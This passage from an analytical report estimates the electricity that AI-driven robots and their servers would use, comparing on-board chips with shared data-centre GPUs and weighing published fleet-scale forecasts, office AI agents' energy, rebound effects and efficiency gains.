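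For its successor, π0.5, Pohland and colleagues found that one A100 shared by four robots was nearly as fast as a Thor on each robot. Each Thor uses 64 watts, which requires 71 watts from the grid. A 300-watt A100 running at full draw in a data centre with a PUE of 1.2 uses 90 watts per robot. The board that stays on the robot adds 28 watts, for a total of 118, so offloading uses two-thirds more electricity for the same work.

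But four robots do not keep an A100 busy. A batch of four takes 158 milliseconds, so if each robot needs an answer every half-second, the GPU has time for three batches, enough for twelve robots. That would bring the total down to 58 watts per robot, less than the Thor uses. However, this assumes that requests arrive evenly spaced, and they don't.

Zhang and colleagues tested how many robots one GPU could serve when requests arrive irregularly. They emulated robots that each requested new movements up to 5.5 times a second, and required a median response time under 150 milliseconds with no errors. Running π0.5, their system served 24 robots. Four other serving systems, using the same GPU and model, served between 9 and 19.

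The GPU was a consumer-grade Blackwell chip. The most powerful of these, the RTX 5090, has a rated power of 575 watts, according to *End-to-End Vision-Language-Action Policies for Autonomous Lunar Rover Docking* (2026). At that draw and a PUE of 1.2, the data centre uses 29 watts per robot if 24 robots share the GPU and 77 watts if nine do.

| Where π0.5 runs | Server and cooling per robot | On-board electronics, at the grid | Total per robot |
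|---|---|---|---|
| Thor on each robot | none | 71 W | 71 W |
| A100 shared by 4 robots | 90 W | 28 W | 118 W |
| A100 shared by 12 robots, ideal timing | 30 W | 28 W | 58 W |
| Consumer Blackwell GPU shared by 24 robots | 29 W | 28 W | 57 W |

The best case saves about 20%. The server figures cover only the GPU and its cooling. Adding 200 watts for the rest of a workstation would raise the last row to about 67 watts and reduce the saving to 6%. Half of the remaining power use comes from the 25-watt board on the robot, which sharing does not reduce.

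#### Energy per action

*LoopQ* measured energy directly, for one request at a time. With efficiently compiled software, π0.5 used 9.6 joules per call on an H100 data-centre GPU, 11.3 on the smaller L4 and 11.5 on a Thor. The Thor's figure covers the whole module, including its processor and memory, while the other two cover only the GPU board. Adding cooling at a PUE of 1.2 raises the H100's figure to 11.5 joules, the same as the Thor's. Charging losses raise the Thor's to 12.8, but the electricity used by the server's processors would more than cancel that 1.3-joule difference. So a data centre saves no electricity when its GPUs aren't shared.

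Software affected energy use more than the choice of chip did. Without compilation, the same model used less energy on the robot's chip, the Thor (17.2 joules), than on the H100 (19.7 joules).

A GPU uses less energy per call when many robots share it. In Zhang and colleagues' test, the GPU answered about 131 requests a second for 24 robots. At 575 watts, that is at most 4.4 joules per call, less than half of what the H100 used when handling one request at a time. Part of the difference comes from their π0.5 using shorter inputs and 8-bit numbers, which require less computation. At the same rate per robot, about 5.5 calls a second, a Thor using 11.5 joules per call would draw 63 watts plus some power while idle, close to the 64 watts from the battery estimate.

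### What favours the data centre

An on-board chip is idle much of the time. π0 uses at most 100 milliseconds of GPU time every 500 milliseconds, so a GPU serving one robot would be busy at most a fifth of the time. Zhang and colleagues recorded requests from their robots and found that requests were in progress 45% to 53% of the time. An idle chip still draws power, and sharing it among several robots reduces its idle time.

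A busy GPU can still have unused arithmetic units. *Efficient Vision-Language-Action Management and Serving for Robot Factories* reports that when π0 ran in batches of four on a recent workstation GPU, the part that interprets images used 52% of the GPU's arithmetic units and the part that generates movements used 15%. The paper's system, Robion, runs the image stage for some robots alongside the movement stage for others. Zhang and colleagues use the same idea with looser timing, and their full set of techniques raised throughput from 55 to 131 requests a second on the same GPU.

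Batching helps VLAs, though not DreamZero, because a VLA spends much of its time waiting for its parameters to arrive from memory, and the GPU needs to fetch them only once per batch. *Serving Agentic Robot Fleets* (He, 2026) timed π0.5 on an H800, a data-centre GPU sold in China. One request took 160 milliseconds and a batch of eight took 249, or about 31 milliseconds per robot.

Sharing also gives each robot access to a faster chip when it needs one. *ROSA* (2026), which describes a serving system for robot factories, reports that a shared pool of GPUs raised a factory's productivity 12-fold compared with giving each robot its own GPU, and 2.4-fold compared with a simpler way of sharing. These figures measure output, not electricity, but robots that finish sooner also use less energy while standing idle.

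A large data centre with a PUE of 1.2 cools its servers more efficiently than a factory cools a cupboard full of GPUs, but this advantage is weaker when the alternative is a Thor on the robot. A Thor needs only a small fan, and removing its heat takes no further electricity unless the building is air-conditioned.

### What works against it

#### Deadlines

A server can batch requests only if the robots can wait. In one test, a single H800 running π0.5 could serve one robot with a deadline of a quarter of a second, eight with half a second, and at least 32, the largest number tested, with a full second. These counts are for robots that ran out of instructions no more than 1% of the time. A batch of eight needs 249 milliseconds, so a quarter-second deadline leaves almost no time to form one.

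An H800 is rated at about 700 watts. At full draw and a PUE of 1.2, the data-centre power per robot would be about 105 watts if eight robots shared one H800 and 26 watts if 32 did. Robots doing delicate work with tight deadlines therefore use several times as much server power as robots carrying boxes across a floor, even with the same model.

Most real work mixes urgent and relaxed requests. In tests by Zhang and colleagues, a GPU running a smaller VLA served 18 robots when every request could wait equally long. It served 14 when they replayed the pattern of requests from real parcel handling, in which just over 60% were urgent.

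Requests from a mixed fleet are also harder to batch. In Robion's largest test, a four-GPU server ran eight different models for 64 robots, or 16 per GPU, and met 98% of their deadlines.

#### Spare capacity

Operators have to size servers for the busiest hour. If 24 robots share a GPU during the day shift and only 12 share it at night, the data-centre power per robot doubles at night, assuming the GPU's power draw stays constant. In practice a GPU draws less when it is partly idle, so the increase is smaller. A cloud provider can use the spare capacity for other customers' work, but a factory with its own edge server usually can't. On-board chips avoid the problem because switching off a robot also switches off its computer.

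#### The network

The network's energy use is the least certain part of the total. Inside a factory it is probably small. If a Wi-Fi access point draws 15 watts and serves ten robots, it adds 1.5 watts per robot.

Sending video to a distant data centre could use much more electricity. In Pohland and colleagues' tests, π0.5's three cameras produced 12 megabits a second after compression, or 5.4 gigabytes an hour. For every 0.01 kilowatt-hours the network used per gigabyte, one robot's video would add 54 watts. That is more than the 43 watts of grid power a robot saves by replacing a 64-watt Thor with a 25-watt board, so offloading would increase total electricity use however many robots shared the data-centre hardware. Per-gigabyte figures tend to overstate the effect of new traffic, though, because routers draw nearly as much power when idle as when busy.

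No study from 2025 or 2026 appears to have metered the robot, the network, the server and the cooling together. *LoopQ* measured chips without servers, Pohland and colleagues metered only the on-board computers, and *Intra-DP* counted only the robot's energy. *ORICF* (2026), a framework for running robot models on edge servers, estimates only the robot's energy saving, using a formula that relates processor load to power. The answers in this section are therefore estimates that combine separate measurements, and they are too imprecise to establish a difference of 10% or 20% between on-board and off-board computing.

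#### Larger models

Offloading also tempts developers to switch to a larger model, and He's study shows how much computation this can require. Its simulated robots used GPT-6 Astra, one of OpenAI's strongest models, as a planner that worked like a coding assistant. The planner looked at the scene, chose a tool, read the result and chose again. One of the tools was π0.5. The system completed 74 of 80 tasks, and the planner made a median of 19 decisions per task.

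To measure server load, He replayed the planner's requests on four H800s using a much smaller substitute model, the 27-billion-parameter Qwen3.6. The four GPUs handled about 2.4 requests a second with 20 robots but only 0.6 with 32, because their memory could no longer hold every robot's growing history and the server had to keep recomputing it. Limiting the number of active robots restored the speed. At 20 robots, the GPUs' rated power comes to about 170 watts per robot including cooling, roughly six times what a well-shared π0.5 needs.

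The robot also uses electricity while it waits for a response. The median call to GPT-6 Astra took 7.8 seconds, while the robot moved for a median of one second between calls. A Unitree G1 humanoid, which draws 135 watts when standing still, would use about 1,050 joules during each wait, around 90 times the energy of one π0.5 call on a Thor.

### Data-centre power per robot

The table gives the data-centre power per robot for each kind of model. The last column adds an assumed 200 watts for the rest of a workstation with a consumer GPU, or an assumed 400 watts per GPU for the rest of a data-centre server. The third row scales the seven-robot result using Ye and colleagues' timings for DreamZero, which are 350 milliseconds with four passes and 150 with one.

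| Model running off-board | Robots per GPU | GPU and cooling | With the rest of the server |
|---|---|---|---|
| VLA (π0.5), well shared | 24 | 29 W | 39 W |
| World action model (DreamZero), one pass | 7 | 240 W | 310 W |
| World action model (DreamZero), four passes | 3 | 560 W | 720 W |
| Planner with 27 billion parameters, on top of a VLA | 5 | 170 W | 260 W |

A reasonable range for one working robot on present hardware is from 40 watts with a VLA to 310 watts with a world action model. The upper figure is based on the untested single-pass model, so it may be too low for robots that have to do the job well.

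The effect on a full-size humanoid depends on how much power the server uses per robot. Suppose the humanoid draws 400 watts, including 64 for a Thor, which takes 444 watts from the grid. If its VLA moves to a well-shared server and a 25-watt board replaces the Thor, the robot takes 401 watts from the grid and the data centre takes 39, for a total of 440. That saves only 1%. If the developer also switches to DreamZero, the total rises to about 710 watts, 60% more than before the move.

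## How much electricity would robots across a whole economy need?

A billion small humanoids, each working eight hours a day with its AI model on a server, would use about 1,170 terawatt-hours (TWh) of electricity a year, servers included. That is roughly 4% of the 28,600 TWh the world used in 2025, an IEA figure reported in Changemakr Asia's *Global electricity demand set to accelerate through 2027*. Larger robots, longer shifts or AI models that need more computing could double or triple the total. But Wood Mackenzie expects only about 10 million humanoids by 2035, and until then most robot electricity will go to arms fixed to factory floors.

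### What the published estimates assume

Wood Mackenzie estimates that the 5 million industrial robots now in operation use 78 TWh a year. It expects all robots to use 363 TWh in 2035, including 6 TWh for humanoids. *How much electricity would a billion robots require* (2026), from the think tank RethinkX, gives a much higher figure for humanoids. It assumes that each robot uses 10 kilowatt-hours (kWh) a day.

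| Estimate | Robots | Electricity per year | Per robot per year | Average power, day and night |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wood Mackenzie, industrial, 2025 | 5 million | 78 TWh | 15,600 kWh | 1,780 W |
| Wood Mackenzie, industrial, 2035 | 16 million | 357 TWh | 22,300 kWh | 2,550 W |
| Wood Mackenzie, humanoid, 2035 | 10 million | 6 TWh | 600 kWh | 68 W |
| RethinkX, humanoid | 1 billion | 3,650 TWh | 3,650 kWh | 417 W |

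#### Industrial robots

Wood Mackenzie's forecast for industrial robots rises to 357 TWh in 2035 because the fleet grows and each robot uses 43% more electricity than today. At today's use per robot, the 16 million robots in the forecast would need 250 TWh. The other 107 TWh comes from the higher use per robot, which the firm does not explain in its announcement. It also describes the 357 TWh as the upper range in one place and as part of the base case in another.

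The fleet of 16 million looks high as well. Wood Mackenzie expects annual installations to grow from 500,000 in 2025 to more than a million by 2032, which fits growth of 12% a year. At that rate, factories would install just under 10 million robots in ten years. With today's 5 million, the total would be about 15 million, even if no robot wore out.

Spencer, Singh and colleagues (2026) are more cautious in *Key Questions on Energy and AI*, the IEA report behind the battery estimate above. They describe installations as roughly level in recent years, at about 550,000 in 2024. If installations stayed at that level for ten years and no robots were retired, the fleet would reach 10.5 million and use about 165 TWh at today's rate per robot, less than half of Wood Mackenzie's figure.

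#### Humanoids

The humanoid forecast rests on a small robot working one shift. Wood Mackenzie estimates that a Unitree G1 costs US$82 a year to run for eight hours a day, at US$0.14 per kWh. The sum works backwards:

82 ÷ 0.14 = 586 kWh per year

586 kWh ÷ (8 hours × 365 days) = 0.2 kW, or 200 watts

This is plausible for a G1, which Deniz and colleagues measured at 135 watts standing still. It assumes the robot works every day of the year. If it worked only 250 days, it would have to draw 293 watts to use the same energy.

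Ten million robots using 586 kWh each a year would need 5.9 TWh, which matches the 6 TWh in the forecast. A billion would need 586 TWh. Wood Mackenzie compares the electricity use of a billion humanoids in 2050 with South Korea's total generation, which is around 600 TWh a year, so it probably used the same figure per robot. The fleet would have to grow by about 36% a year to go from ten million robots in 2035 to a billion in 2050.

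### Why two figures for a billion humanoids differ sixfold

RethinkX's 3,650 TWh is 6.2 times the 586 TWh implied by Wood Mackenzie's figures. Both totals are for a billion robots, so they differ only in energy per robot, which depends on how much power a robot draws and for how long. RethinkX gives no working hours. It describes its 10 kWh per robot per day as a midpoint for scaling up, and notes that heavy work would take more and an idle robot far less.

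A full-size humanoid working around the clock would use about that much. Figure's third-generation robot runs for five hours on a charge and could drain and refill its 2.3 kWh battery 3.9 times a day. That would take 9 kWh from the battery, or 10 kWh from the grid at 90% charging efficiency. The robot would work for about 19.5 hours a day and use about 510 watt-hours of grid electricity per hour of work. It would work 2.4 times as long as Wood Mackenzie's G1 and draw 2.6 times as much power.

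Robot labour is more energy-intensive only because of the difference in power. A robot that works 19.5 hours a day does the work of more than two robots on eight-hour shifts, so an economy would need fewer of them. Comparing fleets by hours worked, rather than by number of robots, accounts for this.

RethinkX argues that electricity needn't limit the number of robots, because people can invest in generation alongside them. It points out that solar plants generated 2,778 TWh in 2025, 30% more than the year before, and that solar output has been doubling about every three years. RethinkX estimates that a billion robots would need about a third more electricity than solar plants generated in 2025. The argument is reasonable for annual energy use if the fleet takes a decade or two to arrive. But the calculation leaves out the servers, and a yearly total doesn't show whether a given place has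 enough capacity when the robots need it.

### The same fleet with its servers

The energy and the capacity that a fleet needs follow from two different sums:

energy per year = robots × hours per day × 365 × power per robot

server capacity = robots working at the same moment × data-centre power per robot

This calculation uses Wood Mackenzie's 200 watts for the robot and assumes another 200 watts in the data centre, which is between the 39 watts estimated above for a well-shared VLA and the 310 watts for a world action model. A billion robots working eight hours a day would then use 584 TWh a year, and their servers would use another 584 TWh. If all the robots worked at the same time, the data centres would need 200 gigawatts (GW).

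| Fleet and hours per day | Robots | Servers | Total | Server capacity if all work at once |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 million, 8 hours | 58 TWh | 58 TWh | 117 TWh | 20 GW |
| 100 million, 16 hours | 117 TWh | 117 TWh | 234 TWh | 20 GW |
| 100 million, 20 hours | 146 TWh | 146 TWh | 292 TWh | 20 GW |
| 1 billion, 8 hours | 584 TWh | 584 TWh | 1,168 TWh | 200 GW |
| 1 billion, 16 hours | 1,168 TWh | 1,168 TWh | 2,336 TWh | 200 GW |
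| 1 billion, 20 hours | 1,460 TWh | 1,460 TWh | 2,920 TWh | 200 GW |

A robot that has to stop to charge can work about 20 hours a day at most. For a given number of robots, longer shifts raise energy use in proportion but don't change the server capacity needed, because the same servers run for more of the day. Longer shifts therefore reduce the capacity needed for a fixed amount of work. Half a billion robots working 16 hours a day use the same energy as a billion working eight, but need 100 GW of servers instead of 200.

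A billion robots on eight-hour shifts, together with their servers, would use about as much electricity in a year as world electricity use grows by annually. The IEA expects that growth to average 1,100 TWh a year until 2030, according to Down To Earth's *Global electricity demand set to surge through 2030*. It also expects electricity use to nearly double by 2050, according to Industrial Info Resources' *IEA Report*. If that means about 55,000 TWh, the robots and their servers would account for about 2%.

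The capacity is harder to accommodate. Spencer and colleagues put the installed capacity of the world's data centres at 114 GW in 2025 and project 277 GW in 2035 in their base case. A billion robots working eight hours a day would need 75% more server capacity than all the world's data centres had in 2025. Servers dedicated to these robots would be used for only a third of the day, whereas data centres run at 48% of capacity on average.

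#### How the model changes the result

The assumed 200 watts for servers could be wrong, depending on which model a developer chooses. The table is for a billion robots working eight-hour shifts, as before, and uses the server estimates from the previous section.

| Model running off-board | Power per robot | Servers' energy per year | Server capacity |
|---|---|---|---|
| VLA, well shared | 39 W | 114 TWh | 39 GW |
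| Example above | 200 W | 584 TWh | 200 GW |
| World action model, one pass | 310 W | 905 TWh | 310 GW |
| World action model, four passes | 720 W | 2,102 TWh | 720 GW |

Servers running a VLA use about a fifth as much electricity as the robots they control, while servers running a four-pass world action model use more than three times as much. This 18-fold difference is much larger than the sixfold gap between published estimates of the robots' own electricity use.

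#### When and where the load arises

The 200 GW assumes that every robot works the same hours. If eight-hour shifts were spread evenly over 24 hours, a third of the fleet would be working at any moment, and demand would fall to 67 GW. Servers in one time zone could in principle work for robots in another, but light in optical fibre needs about 100 milliseconds to travel 10,000 kilometres and back. A planning layer can tolerate that delay, but a model that generates movements performs worse with it, as the parcel-handling tests described above showed, so its servers have to be nearer and cannot serve robots in distant time zones. The operator could instead sell computing time to other customers while the robots are idle.

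Offloading computation also makes electricity demand less flexible. Owners can charge spare batteries for on-board computers at night, when demand is low, but a server has to draw electricity while the robot works. If most robots work day shifts, their servers add to the grid's load in the same hours as offices and factories.

Robots themselves draw power at the factory. Liew, in *Rise of the robots*, expects the greatest effect where automation coincides with industrial growth and electrification. Wood Mackenzie puts China's share of industrial robot installations at over 70%, while Spencer and colleagues put it at more than half. The servers can be elsewhere if the delay is short enough, so off-board compute lets a company move part of the load away from a crowded factory grid.

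#### The next ten years

The loads that seem likely by 2035 are much smaller. If ten million humanoids each used 200 watts of server power in a data centre, they would need 2 GW and about 6 TWh a year. If all 16 million industrial robots in Wood Mackenzie's forecast also used 200 watts of off-board compute around the clock, they would add 3.2 GW and 28 TWh a year, or 8% of what the arms' own motors, tools and controllers use.

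#### A whole economy's working hours

About 3.5 billion people work roughly 2,000 hours a year each, or about 7 trillion hours in total. A billion robots working eight hours every day would work 2.9 trillion hours a year. At 20 hours a day, they would work 7.3 trillion, slightly more than all human workers together.

A small humanoid with a well-shared VLA uses about 0.24 kWh per hour of work, servers included. A full-size humanoid that draws 444 watts from the grid and uses a one-pass world action model needs about 0.75 kWh. Seven trillion hours of work would take between 1,700 and 5,300 TWh a year, or 6% to 18% of the electricity the world used in 2025. This assumes that robots work as fast as people do. At half the speed and the same power draw, they would use twice the electricity. The estimate also assumes that a robot does every job, although many jobs consist of computer work that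 an AI agent could do without a robot.

### Whether existing forecasts include the servers

Wood Mackenzie's figure of 363 TWh almost certainly leaves out off-board inference. The firm's announcement excludes the servers that train robot models and does not mention the servers that run them. For humanoids, the firm assumes 200 watts per robot, which is no more than the robot itself would use.

The IEA counts servers without asking what they do. Its model, which Spencer and colleagues describe, starts from the number of servers that manufacturers ship and calculates the average power of each as:

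server power = (maximum power − idle power) × utilisation + idle power

Utilisation is the share of the server's capacity in use. The IEA adds the power of storage and network equipment to that of the servers and multiplies the sum by the data centre's PUE. The forecast therefore includes GPU servers that run robot models in data centres, but does not list them separately. The report has a chapter on robots, which covers their batteries, prices and effect on industrial competitiveness, but it contains no estimate of their electricity use.

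A forecast built this way includes robot inference only to the extent that the people projecting server sales expected it. The main shipment projections run to 2028, when there will be few humanoids, so how much of a large robot fleet's demand in 2035 the forecast includes depends on how the IEA extends the trend. The model also excludes the computers inside robots, which aren't servers, and the networks that carry data between users and data centres, such as 5G towers. It would probably miss a workstation beside a production line too.

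For 100 million robots, the omission is smaller than the uncertainty in the forecasts. The IEA's high case for 2035 has 383 GW of data centres, 106 GW more than its base case, while the robots in the example need only 20 GW. Forecasters have also been revising their numbers by more than 20 GW. The research firm BloombergNEF expects data centres in the United States alone to need 194 GW by 2035 (James, 2026, *Data centers forecast to use 20% of US power by 2035*), up from the 106 GW it expected seven months earlier.

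A billion robots would need 200 GW, nearly twice the gap between the IEA's base and high cases. Their servers would use 584 TWh a year, more than the 485 TWh that all data centres used in 2025. That would be a large addition even to the roughly 1,000 TWh that the IEA now projects for 2030, according to Euronews' *Data centre energy demand could double by 2030, IEA warns* (2026). But the forecasts stop well before anyone expects a billion robots, so they could hardly include them.

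### Office work on the same data centres

AI agents that write software, analyse accounts or answer customers run on the same kind of servers as robot models and compete with those models for capacity. Their electricity use is harder to estimate than that of robots, because an agent has no body whose power draw an engineer could measure.

One public model of this demand starts from the amount of work that AI does and derives the electricity from what it costs. The unit is an eight-hour human workday, and the author counts how many tokens, the word fragments that a language model reads and writes, an AI needs to do the same work. With the model's central values, the steps are:

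1. A workday of work takes about 12 million tokens.
2. At about US$1.40 per million tokens, the customer pays about US$17.
3. The provider spends about 60% of that, or US$10, on delivering the service.
4. Electricity makes up about 12% of the delivery cost, or US$1.20.
5. At US$0.06 per kWh, that buys about 20 kWh.

If AI did the work of a billion people for 250 days a year, it would use about 5,000 TWh, more than a sixth of the electricity the world used in 2025. AI that matched the output of the entire human workforce would need about 20,000 TWh.

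The result depends most on the number of tokens, which is also the least certain input. The author first assumed about 140 million tokens per workday at US$5 per million. With those inputs, the same steps give 840 kWh per workday, and a billion AI workers would use about seven times the world's electricity. A reader then pointed to SemiAnalysis's data on its own use of AI agents. In that data, eight hours of analysts' work cost roughly US$7 to US$30, or 7 to 30 million tokens at about US$1 per million. The author lowered both the token count and the price, and the result fell about 40-fold.

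The revised estimate may still be too high. Twenty kWh for 12 million tokens is 6 joules per token, which is high for a workload made up mostly of earlier text that the server has stored and does not have to process again. The author calculates electricity use from prices, so the estimate will be too high if a provider charges a high margin on its best model or spends more on chips than the author assumes. But agents may need more tokens for work that is harder to divide into steps and check than the analysts' tasks were, which would raise the estimate. The author allows for a range of half a million to 70 million tokens per workday.

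The model also holds energy per token constant, although the IEA finds that the energy AI uses per task has recently fallen at least tenfold a year. But over the same period, customers have moved to agents, which can use hundreds or thousands of times more energy per request than a simple text answer.

The estimated 20 kWh for a workday of office work is about six times what the small humanoid and its server together use in an eight-hour shift. The server accounts for only 1.6 kWh of the humanoid's total, so if office work and physical work were automated on a similar scale, the office agents would probably take most of the data-centre capacity. However, the office estimate has already changed 40-fold, and the comparison would also change if the robots used heavy models.

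The two kinds of demand also overlap inside robots. A robot with a language-model planner, like those in He's experiments, uses tokens as an office agent does, and the server estimate for a VLA alone would not include them.

### Energy demand from faster growth

The estimates so far add up the electricity that machines use. The IEA has also estimated how much more energy the world would use if AI made it richer. Its current summary puts the increase in global energy demand at 1% to 4% in 2035, compared with a world without that economic boost. An earlier copy of the full report by Spencer and colleagues gives 0.9% to 2.6%, or 6 to 19 exajoules (EJ, each equal to 278 TWh). These figures cover all energy, including fuel for vehicles and furnaces.

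The estimate begins with experiments in which people did tasks with and without AI. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) used such results to calculate how much more productive each sector of each country could become, then followed the effects through trade. In the earlier copy, AI raises world economic output by 1.3% to 3.8% by 2035. The IEA fed that extra output into its energy models for each major economy.

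The experiments that Spencer and colleagues list cover professional writing, programming, consulting and customer support, and none involves a robot. The gains are therefore mostly in knowledge-intensive services in rich countries, where extra output takes little extra energy. In advanced economies, energy use per person has fallen by 15% since the mid-2000s, while output per person has risen by a quarter.

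Growth from robots would probably use more energy than other growth, because robots make, move and build things, and factories, mines and building sites use more energy per dollar of output than banks or law firms do. Estimates per robot leave this out. For example, they count the electricity a welding robot uses but not the energy needed to make the extra steel it welds.

A rough calculation suggests that this indirect demand would exceed the robots' own. Since 2000, world output has grown by 3.3% a year and energy demand by 1.9%, so each extra 1% of output has come with about 0.6% more energy. On the IEA's baseline, 0.6% of energy demand is about 4 EJ, or 1,100 TWh, nearly the same as the electricity that a billion small humanoids and their servers would use. A billion robots would surely raise world output by more than 1%, so the extra economic activity would use more energy than the robots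 themselves. Much of that energy would be fuel, so only part of it would add to the load on the grid.

AI could also save energy. The IEA estimates that known uses, such as tuning industrial processes, could save more than 13 EJ by 2035 if companies adopt them widely. That is as much energy as RethinkX's billion robots would use. The IEA does not subtract these savings from the extra demand from AI-driven growth, because the two estimates differ too much in certainty. It also finds that energy policy and technology matter much more to future demand than AI-driven growth does.

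The IEA's range describes AI that speeds up office work at a moderate pace, which is far short of economy-wide automation. Its report cites scenarios by the economists Korinek and Suh in which output grows by 18% a year once artificial general intelligence arrives, meaning AI that can do any intellectual work a person can. If energy demand grew at its historical ratio to output growth, it would rise by about 10% a year and double in seven years. That ratio may well not hold when output grows so fast, but such growth would put far more pressure on energy supply than the robots' batteries and servers.

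## Can more efficient chips and models remove the constraint?

Efficiency gains could fit a very large robot fleet into the planned growth of data centres, but only if the robots' models stop growing. If a billion robots running today's vision-language-action (VLA) models had a tenth of the AI servers that the IEA expects manufacturers to ship over a decade, each robot would have to use about 40% less server power. Chips would achieve that in roughly two years at their recent rate of improvement. If the same fleet ran a world action model, server power per robot would have to fall by a factor of 13.

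### Why energy per task has fallen so fast

The best evidence that efficiency can remove the constraint is the tenfold yearly fall in energy per AI task that Spencer and colleagues report. Google's *Our approach to energy innovation and AI's environmental footprint* reports an even steeper fall for its Gemini app, where the energy used by the median text prompt fell 33-fold in 12 months, to 0.24 watt-hours in 2025. Spencer and colleagues calculate that 10 billion queries a day, about as many as all internet searches, would use 3.6 TWh a year even at a high estimate of 1 watt-hour each. That is less than 1% of the electricity data centres use.

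Better chips account for little of this. Leading AI chips have done 30% to 40% more computing per watt each year over the past decade, and the gains are slowing. A tenfold yearly fall therefore requires a further factor of about seven from software and the way operators run their servers.

Saad-Falcon, Narayan and colleagues (2025), in *Intelligence per Watt*, measured several of these methods on text models:

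- **Smaller models.** The team simulated a day of 80 million queries and sent the easier ones to models with 4 to 20 billion parameters on a desktop chip, instead of a 235-billion-parameter model on a data-centre GPU. Energy use fell by 64%, even though the software that sorted the queries was right only 80% of the time.
- **Lower precision.** Storing each parameter in 4 bits instead of 16 means moving less data and doing simpler arithmetic. It cut energy use by a factor of 3 to 3.5, at a cost of about 2.5 percentage points of accuracy for each halving of the bits.
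- **Batching.** Processing 64 requests together on a Blackwell GPU gave 11 to 20 times more accuracy per joule than processing them singly.

Operators also use caching, in which the server keeps its intermediate results for text it has already processed, such as long instructions that precede every question.

Operators can make most of these savings only once, apart from those that come from shrinking models. A server that already runs 4-bit models in large batches can't save the same amount again, and going below 4 bits needs new training methods and chips that few companies make.

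Efficiency gains have offset most of the growth in data-centre use before. According to *The environmental impact of ICT* (2026), data-centre workload once grew by 340% while energy use grew by only 20% to 70%. Each unit of work must have needed about a third as much energy by the end.

### Why total electricity use still rises

AI-focused data centres used 50% more electricity in 2025, according to Spencer and colleagues. If energy per task fell tenfold for every kind of task, the amount of AI work must have grown about 15-fold.

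Google's figures show the same pattern. The company said in its *Q3 earnings call* that it was processing more than 1.3 quadrillion tokens a month, over 20 times as many as a year earlier. Its electricity demand grew by 37% in 2025, the largest increase in its history, according to Trellis' *Google's AI expansion weighs heavily on climate goals*. Efficiency gains offset most of the growth in tokens, but not all of it. Customers' use of Google's programming interfaces has since risen from 7 billion tokens a minute, reported in its results for the third quarter of 2025, to about 22 billion, reported in its *Q2 2026 earnings call* (2026).

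The median prompt's electricity use is also a poor guide to the total, because a few heavy tasks can outweigh many light ones. Spencer and colleagues estimate that the GPU electricity for one request varies a thousandfold, from about 0.05 to 50 watt-hours, depending on the model and on whether it answers directly or works through a task as an agent.

The forecast of 950 TWh for data centres in 2030 already assumes substantial efficiency gains, so subtracting those gains again when asking whether there will be enough electricity for robots would count them twice.

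### The rebound effect

When a service becomes cheaper to run, people use more of it, and the extra use offsets some or all of the energy savings. Economists call this the rebound effect, or the Jevons paradox when total energy use goes up. William Stanley Jevons observed in 1865 that more efficient steam engines had increased Britain's coal consumption.

*Efficiency Will Not Lead to Sustainable Reasoning AI* (2025) gives two conditions for a direct rebound, a gain in efficiency and demand that responds to price. Price elasticity, the usual measure of that response, is the percentage by which use rises when the price falls by 1%.

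Suppose a service handles a million tasks a year with 100 megawatt-hours of electricity, and new software halves both the electricity and the price per task.

| Price elasticity | Tasks per year | Electricity per year |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.41 million | 71 MWh |
| 1.0 | 2.00 million | 100 MWh |
| 1.2 | 2.30 million | 115 MWh |

Efficiency gains raise total electricity use only if the elasticity of demand is above 1. For cloud computing, *Useful Work Can Increase Energy Use* (2026) lists estimates from about 0.5 in a recent study to 1.2 for Amazon's cloud in 2013. For language models, *The Emerging Market for Intelligence* (Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues, 2025) estimates a short-run elasticity just above 1 and concludes that there is limited scope for a Jevons paradox. That estimate is preliminary, and the long-run elasticity may be higher because customers have more time to find new uses.

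The example assumes that the price falls as fast as electricity use. Software that gets twice the work from each GPU can achieve this because it also halves the number of GPUs needed. A chip that only saves electricity lowers the price by much less. If electricity is 12% of the cost of delivering AI, as in the office-work estimate above, halving electricity use lowers the cost by 6%. Even at an elasticity of 1.2, AI use would then grow by only about 8%, and electricity use would fall to 54 megawatt-hours.

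The number of robots in use depends on the cost of the whole machine and its upkeep, so cheaper inference alone would probably add few robots. A rebound in electricity use is more likely to come from developers who spend the savings on running larger models.

### AI computing in an energy model

Kim, Ahn and colleagues (2026), in *Efficiency vs Demand in AI Electricity*, tested how efficiency and demand balance over decades. They added AI computing to the Global Change Analysis Model (GCAM), which simulates how energy supply, energy demand and the economy develop together, and ran it for the United States. Electricity for AI is the product of two quantities:

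electricity = amount of computing × electricity per unit of computing

GCAM calculates demand for AI computing from income and the price of that computing. In the central case, demand rises by 2.5% for each 1% rise in income and falls by 0.7% for each 1% rise in price. With no efficiency gains, AI data centres use about 420 TWh in 2030 and 830 TWh in 2050, roughly a tenth of US electricity.

The researchers then tried two efficiency paths. On the rapid path, performance doubles every 2.34 years until 2035, or grows about 34% a year. Electricity demand falls so low on this path that they treat the path as a stress test and not a forecast. On the slow path, performance grows by about 180% a decade, or 11% a year, and demand falls by less.

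Electricity use depended most on how strongly demand responded to income. When a 1% rise in income raised demand by 3.5% instead of 2.5%, mid-century electricity use was about 150% higher. On the rapid path, growing demand outweighed efficiency only if the response to income was very strong, but on the slow path a moderate response was enough. Varying the response to price from 0.2 to 1.2 changed electricity use by no more than 5%. Kim and colleagues infer that price-based policies alone would do little. That may be right, but the test doesn't show what a steep price rise would do. If the price of AI computing hardly moves in the simulation, changing how people respond to it can't have much effect.

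The responses to income and price are assumptions, and the income response is on the high side. Kim and colleagues cite 1.6 to 2.0 for comparable services but use 2.5 in their central case. The model also leaves out robots and local grid limits.

It is still useful for thinking about an economy that automates quickly. In Korinek and Suh's scenarios, output grows by 18% a year. With a response of 2.5, demand for AI computing would then grow by about 51% a year, and electricity for AI would rise by about 12% a year even on the rapid path.

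### Which gains carry over to robots

Most of the measured gains come from text models, and robots can use only some of them.

Batching helps robot models much less than text models. Text models gained a factor of 11 to 20, whereas π0.5 used roughly half as much energy per call on a GPU shared by 24 robots as on one serving single requests, and batching was only part of the reason. DreamZero gains nothing from batching. A robot with its own chip can't batch at all, and *Beyond LLM Serving* (2026) notes that software for serving text models was not built for robots like this. The study ran four VLAs through 43,200 episodes of robot control and found no setting that was best for accuracy, speed and energy at once.

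Developers have already used much of the gain from lower precision. The serving tests described above ran DreamZero at 4-bit precision and π0.5 at 8-bit. Caching saves little computation for a VLA because only the instruction stays the same between calls, while the camera images change every time.

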